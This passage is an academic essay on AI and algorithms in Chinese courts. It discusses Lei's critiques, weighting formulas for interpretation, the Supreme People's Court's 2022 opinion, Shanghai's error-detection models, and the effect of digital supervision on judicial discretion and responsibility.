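The reading based on wording and context wins by 15.3 to 14.4 on the simple scores but loses by 7.3 to 10.4 after the deductions. Wen prefers the version with deductions when the arguments diverge widely, because a literal reading can do too much damage to purpose and values. A small change in weight also reverses the simple result. If the weight of wording drops from 5 to 4, the score for wording falls to 8.4 and this reading loses by 13.2 to 14.4.

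Wen would get the weights from experts or from a statistical analysis of past judgments, and admits that arbitrary weights would cancel out the benefit of precision. Adding up scores also creates a legal problem in the courier's case, because a strong road safety argument could outweigh the wording "designed for" and lead to her conviction for something the statute doesn't cover. In criminal law, wording usually limits what the other arguments can achieve, and no weight can represent that limit. A programmer could add it as a separate rule, but a lawyer would first need to determine how broadly the words can be read.

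The formula is still useful because two judges who reach different results can see whether they disagree about the evidence or about how much purpose should count. Wen keeps such algorithms optional and reserves them for difficult cases that ordinary methods don't settle. A judge could reject a result that defies common sense but would have to explain why. Wen's proposal is consistent with Lei's claim that algorithms cannot replace creative interpretation, although Wen gives them a larger role in it than Lei does.

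### When the rules run out or misfire

Lei's claim about gaps in the law seems strongest against a program that only extends past patterns, since no court has yet decided a case like the pedestrian's. But judges also fill gaps by reasoning from related rules. A language model could reason that people who make a vehicle more dangerous should bear the extra risk, as the owners of motorcycles do, and conclude that the courier should pay. So the lack of a precedent does not, in principle, prevent an algorithm from deciding the case.

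Li and colleagues say existing systems tend to apply a legal doctrine as a checklist and cite earlier cases because they share keywords with the current one. In their example, where a lockdown makes a festival impossible, a program may conclude that the organiser owes nothing for the venue, while a court might consider splitting the loss. These criticisms apply to particular systems, and they think a better design could fix these problems.

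A model might apply the 55 kg limit blindly and classify a bicycle as a motor vehicle because of its child seat, or it might find exceptions too readily, because almost every rule looks harsh in some case. The judge has to decide whether the legislature overlooked child seats or deliberately chose a blunt limit that police could enforce with a scale. Old drafts and debates may answer that. If they don't, the judge has to choose how far to respect the wording, and that choice also affects later riders.

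Lei may be using "real" gap-filling and correction to mean a ruling that binds people, which again depends on a court's authority and not on how well a program reasons. If Lei means that programs can't work out a good exception, the claim needs a test that Shen and colleagues didn't run. Judges would grade answers from models and other judges, without knowing who wrote them, on cases like the child seat, where the wording leads to a bad result.

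## What role AI should have in court, and who answers for the judgment

Even if programs learned to find good exceptions to a rule, courts would still have to decide how to use those programs. Lei's 2026 article considers this question through the dispute between functionalists, who treat law as a tool and judge courts by results, and normativists, who put the law and people's rights first.

Lei describes three conflicts between these views in digital courts. The first, about knowledge, is whether a court should rely on computing data or on argument. The second is the old conflict between efficiency and fairness in digital form. The third is about power, because technology can make courts more capable but can also distort the power they exercise.

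Suppose a court buys a program that predicts the outcome of small-loan cases and drafts the judgments. A functionalist would look at how long cases take, what they cost and how many people appeal. A normativist would ask whether a borrower could contest the reasons given in a judgment. The program also records how far each judge departs from its predictions, and the court's president could use that record to detect corruption or to pressure honest judges.

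### When the two views conflict

Lei combines the two views, proposing "normativism as the foundation, functionalism as the instrument" (规范主义为基，功能主义为器). The metaphor is most naturally read as an order of priority, though it isn't a rule for settling conflicts. On this reading, the law and people's rights determine what a court may do, and results guide its choice among the permitted options. If the program could halve waiting times by skipping a hearing the borrower is entitled to, the court would have to refuse, however good the predictions were.

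This order helps less when the law supports both sides. Suppose a court receives 1,000 small claims a year and can finish either 500 with detailed reasons or all 1,000 with standard paragraphs and a sentence or two on what is special about each case. A court that makes people wait years for their money also fails to protect their rights. Lei's formula rules out judgments without reasons, but it doesn't determine how detailed the reasons must be.

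A functionalist might reply that the foundation is unnecessary, since courts that ignore rights lose public trust, which is also a bad result. The two views would then agree most of the time, but Lei's order would still make a difference when nobody noticed a violation or most people approved of it.

### What a corpus can tell a judge

In the 2025 article, Lei accepts modest help from digital technology. Lei's example is corpus linguistics, the study of how people use words in large collections of text. Lei thinks it has changed both the information available for interpreting law and how lawyers apply their methods.

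In the invented case of the drunk courier, the judge had to decide whether "designed for" 25 km/h refers to the factory's design or to the rebuilt bicycle. Suppose a search of newspapers and manuals finds 500 sentences in which a machine is "designed for" some speed or load, and the phrase refers to the maker's design in 460 of them and to a later conversion in 40. The judge could conclude that most readers would take the phrase to mean the factory's design, a reading that favours the courier.

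But suppose only 50 of the 500 sentences are about converted machines. The 40 uses are then 80% of the sentences that resemble the courier's case, so the same search supports the opposite reading. People may seldom use the phrase for conversions only because they seldom write about them.

The judge needs legal methodology to decide which count to use, whether ordinary usage should prevail over a technical meaning, and whether fair warning to riders matters more than road safety. The corpus search can't settle these questions, but it gives the judge better evidence of usage than intuition does, and the prosecutor can repeat it and challenge the choice of texts. This is a plausible example of what Lei means by saying that algorithms and legal methods should strengthen each other.

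### The Supreme People's Court's 2022 opinion

In its 2022 opinion, the Supreme People's Court set the goal that by 2025 courts would have a largely complete set of judicial AI applications that noticeably reduced judges' routine work. By 2030, AI should support every stage of a case and reduce that work substantially, under principles that society generally accepts. Both goals also include preventing corruption and serving social governance, so they are largely functionalist in Lei's sense.

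The rule on AI's role is closer to normativism. AI may not replace the judge, however advanced the technology becomes. Its output is only a reference. Judges must make the decision, and whoever decides the case is responsible for it. Users may decline AI assistance or stop using it at any time.

Lei and the court both want AI in a supporting role. The court's ban on replacing judges with AI doesn't depend on what AI can do, so it would still apply if Lei's doubts about its abilities proved wrong. The opinion gives no reason for the ban, but Lei's view that judging means giving reasons could supply one.

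However, the opinion also allows courts to use AI output as a reference when they supervise judges, not only when they decide cases. It lists deviation warnings under court management, separately from the tools that help with cases. A judge can presumably ignore a list of similar cases, but it is less clear that a judge can opt out of a warning that also goes to a supervisor.

The opinion is also a weak basis for a complaint. Papagianneas and Junius (2023), in *Fairness and justice through automation in China's smart courts*, describe such opinions as "soft law", which directs the lower courts but cannot be cited by judges. A defendant who suspected that a judge had copied a program's answer would need a firmer rule. In *数字司法实践的刑事程序规制* (2025), Zheng Xi (郑曦), a law professor in Beijing, proposes creating one through the revision of the Criminal Procedure Law, which would regulate AI-assisted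 case handling, define the relationship between officials and their tools, and strengthen the defence.

The rules the Supreme People's Court was drafting in November 2026 will probably keep the same division of roles, since the heading of its notice began with "judges lead, technology assists".

### Jia Yu's case for digital courts

Jia Yu (贾宇), then president of the Shanghai High People's Court, argued for a more ambitious programme in *论数字法院* ("On Digital Courts", 2024). Chinese courts received more than 13 million cases in 2012 and more than 33 million in 2022, while the number of judges hardly changed. Judges in the lowest courts finished an average of 274 cases each in 2022, more than one per working day. Jia argued that under this pressure judges put deadlines before quality, and that appeals and occasional case reviews catch too few of their mistakes.

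Jia's remedy is to search court data continuously for signs of error. Shanghai's courts broke 4.83 million judgments from six years, along with other case documents, into 1.34 billion data points. Judges suggest a problem to look for and help build a set of search rules, called a model, to detect it. The court tests the model on old cases, first locally and then across the city, before connecting it to the software judges use to handle their files. By June 2024, judges had proposed more than 6,000 uses, and the courts had built 1,390 models and connected over 320 of them.

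Many of these models compare records rather than predict judgments. One finds debtors who have paid but are still under a court ban on luxury spending. Another flags cases where several judgments about the same road accident together exceed the compulsory insurance limit. A model for detecting fraudulent lawsuits over Shanghai's scarce and valuable number plates produced 923 leads, though Jia doesn't report how many proved to be fraud. A judge handling one file could easily miss such things, and a program can point them out without weakening the judge's reasoning. These models are the best evidence for treating technology as an instrument in Lei's sense.

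Other models are harder to reconcile with Lei's position. Shanghai found that certain representatives won suspended sentences for their clients far more often than normal. The system now alerts court leaders to these representatives' cases, which the leaders must review within a set time. The pattern may indicate bribery, but a good lawyer or one who takes mostly minor cases would show it too. A defendant could therefore face extra scrutiny because of the sentences his representative's other clients received.

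Jia insists that algorithms should provide only reference answers, even at the most advanced stage of digital courts, and that judges must remain in charge. Citing Lei's 2022 article, Jia says that people are better at value judgments while machines are better at searching and comparing. Yet Jia also expects standardised, automated judgments to greatly improve the law and public trust in the courts. If a program finds the facts, selects the law and reasons to a result, the judge in charge may do little more than approve its work.

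### Whether a supporting role stays supporting

Shanghai's judges must check each warning and respond to it. Under Jia's scheme, a judge who ignores warnings, seriously breaks the law or legal procedure, and causes a major error can face a disciplinary inquiry as well as a review of the case. Disagreeing with a warning isn't enough to trigger an inquiry, since the judge must also have acted unlawfully. But rejecting a warning still carries a personal risk that following it probably avoids.

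In the invented case of the phone thief, the formula predicted seven months. A judge who believes 14 months is right can keep the draft and explain why, but if a higher court later finds the sentence too harsh, the file will show that the judge had a warning. If the judge cuts the sentence to seven months, the file will show that it was in line with other courts' sentences, even if it turns out to be too lenient. A cautious judge might therefore choose seven months without being persuaded that it is right.

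Fan Chuanming (樊传明), a law professor in Shanghai, argues in *被敞视的法官* ("The Judge Under Observation", 2024) that digital systems create this kind of pressure throughout a case. Supervisors used to approve certain decisions in advance and review others afterwards, mostly on paper. Now they can follow a case as the judge works on it, and the judge can't see who is watching, or whether anyone is. A system in Taizhou, a city in Zhejiang, monitors 60 risk indicators and issues red, yellow and blue warnings.

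Fan compares this with the panopticon, Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which a guard in a central tower can see into every cell. The philosopher Michel Foucault argued that prisoners who might be watched at any moment begin to control themselves. For judges, the pressure comes from performance reviews, which affect their rank, their bonuses and whether they keep their posts. Fan thinks a judge who cares about these things will use less discretion and stick to formal standards.

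The result may be uniform without being consistent in principle. Fan, who draws on the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, wants judges to ask what purpose a rule serves and to depart from earlier decisions when that purpose requires it. Two drunk riders may deserve different sentences under the same principle. Fan also cites Lei's 2022 article for the point that showing judges similar cases can make rulings more uniform but weaken substantive justice.

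Fan acknowledges that supervision also has advantages. Judges can be biased, careless or corrupt, and a record of each step makes this easier to discover. The record can also restrain supervisors. Papagianneas and Junius describe a platform in Yibin, a city in Sichuan, that selects cases by keyword and requires senior staff to review them. It logs the actions of both judges and supervisors, which could expose a court leader who interferes improperly.

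Papagianneas and Junius also challenge the assumption that control over judges is an unfortunate side effect. They analysed plans, rules and official case studies to find out what the authorities mean by fairness. In these documents, fair procedure consists largely of consistent steps, internal discipline and public visibility, and it serves the Communist Party's legitimacy, social stability and convenience for litigants. Closer supervision therefore makes the courts fairer by the official standard. In Lei's terms, this makes functionalism the foundation and legal procedure its instrument, which is the reverse of what Lei proposes.

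These studies show what incentives judges face and what officials intend, but not how often judges defer to a program's output. Zuo's interviews in 2019 suggest that many judges ignored their tools, although an optional search is easier to ignore than a warning that requires a reply. Papagianneas and Junius also note that there was no empirical proof that the national similar-case system made outcomes more consistent.

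A high acceptance rate wouldn't prove deference either, because the judges might agree with good suggestions. Suppose 40 of 100 judges sentence the phone thief to 14 months when they see only the file, but 10 of another 100 do so when they also see the prediction of seven months. The prediction has influenced about 30 judges, but it may have corrected their mistakes. Researchers would need to include suggestions they know to be wrong and count how many judges follow them.

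One way to limit deference is to give simple cases and routine tasks to AI and leave difficult cases to human judges, as Wang proposes. But somebody has to sort the cases, and the 2022 opinion lists sorting among the tasks for AI. The courier's case looks simple, with a high alcohol reading and a speed test of 41 km/h. It becomes difficult only when someone asks what "designed for" means, and a program that missed that question could classify the case as simple.

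Yang suggests leaving room for judges' discretion and creating a procedure for objecting when the court treats another case as similar. The man in the invented loan dispute could then argue that the program had compared him with the wrong group. His objection would also give the judge a reason on the record for departing from the program's answer. To object, the parties would need to know which cases the judge had seen.

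### Who answers for a wrong judgment

Lei's call for "responsible" innovation in digital justice concerns how courts develop technology. It doesn't settle who answers for a wrong judgment, so readers have to infer that from Lei's view of judging. If judging means giving reasons, the judge who signs a judgment must answer for its reasons, including any that a program drafted. The judge couldn't justify the judgment to the losing party by saying that the system recommended it, or that people in their position usually lose.

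This inference agrees with the 2022 opinion and with the slogan of China's judicial responsibility reforms that those who hear a case should decide it and those who decide it should answer for it. The rule gives judges a strong reason to check a program's work and prevents a court from blaming the software. Chinese judges have a lot at stake because the reforms made them responsible for their decisions for life.

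But it is fair to hold judges responsible only for what they can control. Fan explains that judges are liable for unlawful judging if they break the law deliberately, or if their gross negligence leads to a wrong decision with serious consequences. A judge who signs a draft citing an invented statute could have checked the citation in a minute. It is harder to blame a judge who relies on a summary that leaves out one page of a 3,000-page file. If reading the file takes six hours and checking the summary properly takes five, the summary saves only one. A court that counts on saving more must accept that judges will miss some errors.

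Some mistakes are beyond any one judge's control. If a model uses the wrong threshold, hundreds of judges may receive false warnings, but each will see only a few, so the people who proposed, tested and approved the model are better placed to find the error. Jia's procedure identifies those people and has judges report whether the warnings helped. Yet a model that performs badly is revised or withdrawn, while a judge who ignores a warning may face a disciplinary inquiry.

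A court leader may act on a false alert and press the judge to change a sentence. The judge still signs the judgment, although someone else has partly decided the case. Fan concludes that digital supervision strengthens judicial responsibility by checking judges more closely, but also undermines it by discouraging them from interpreting the law for themselves. Under the reformers' own slogan, the leader should also answer for the changed sentence, and the system's log could help prove who asked for the change.
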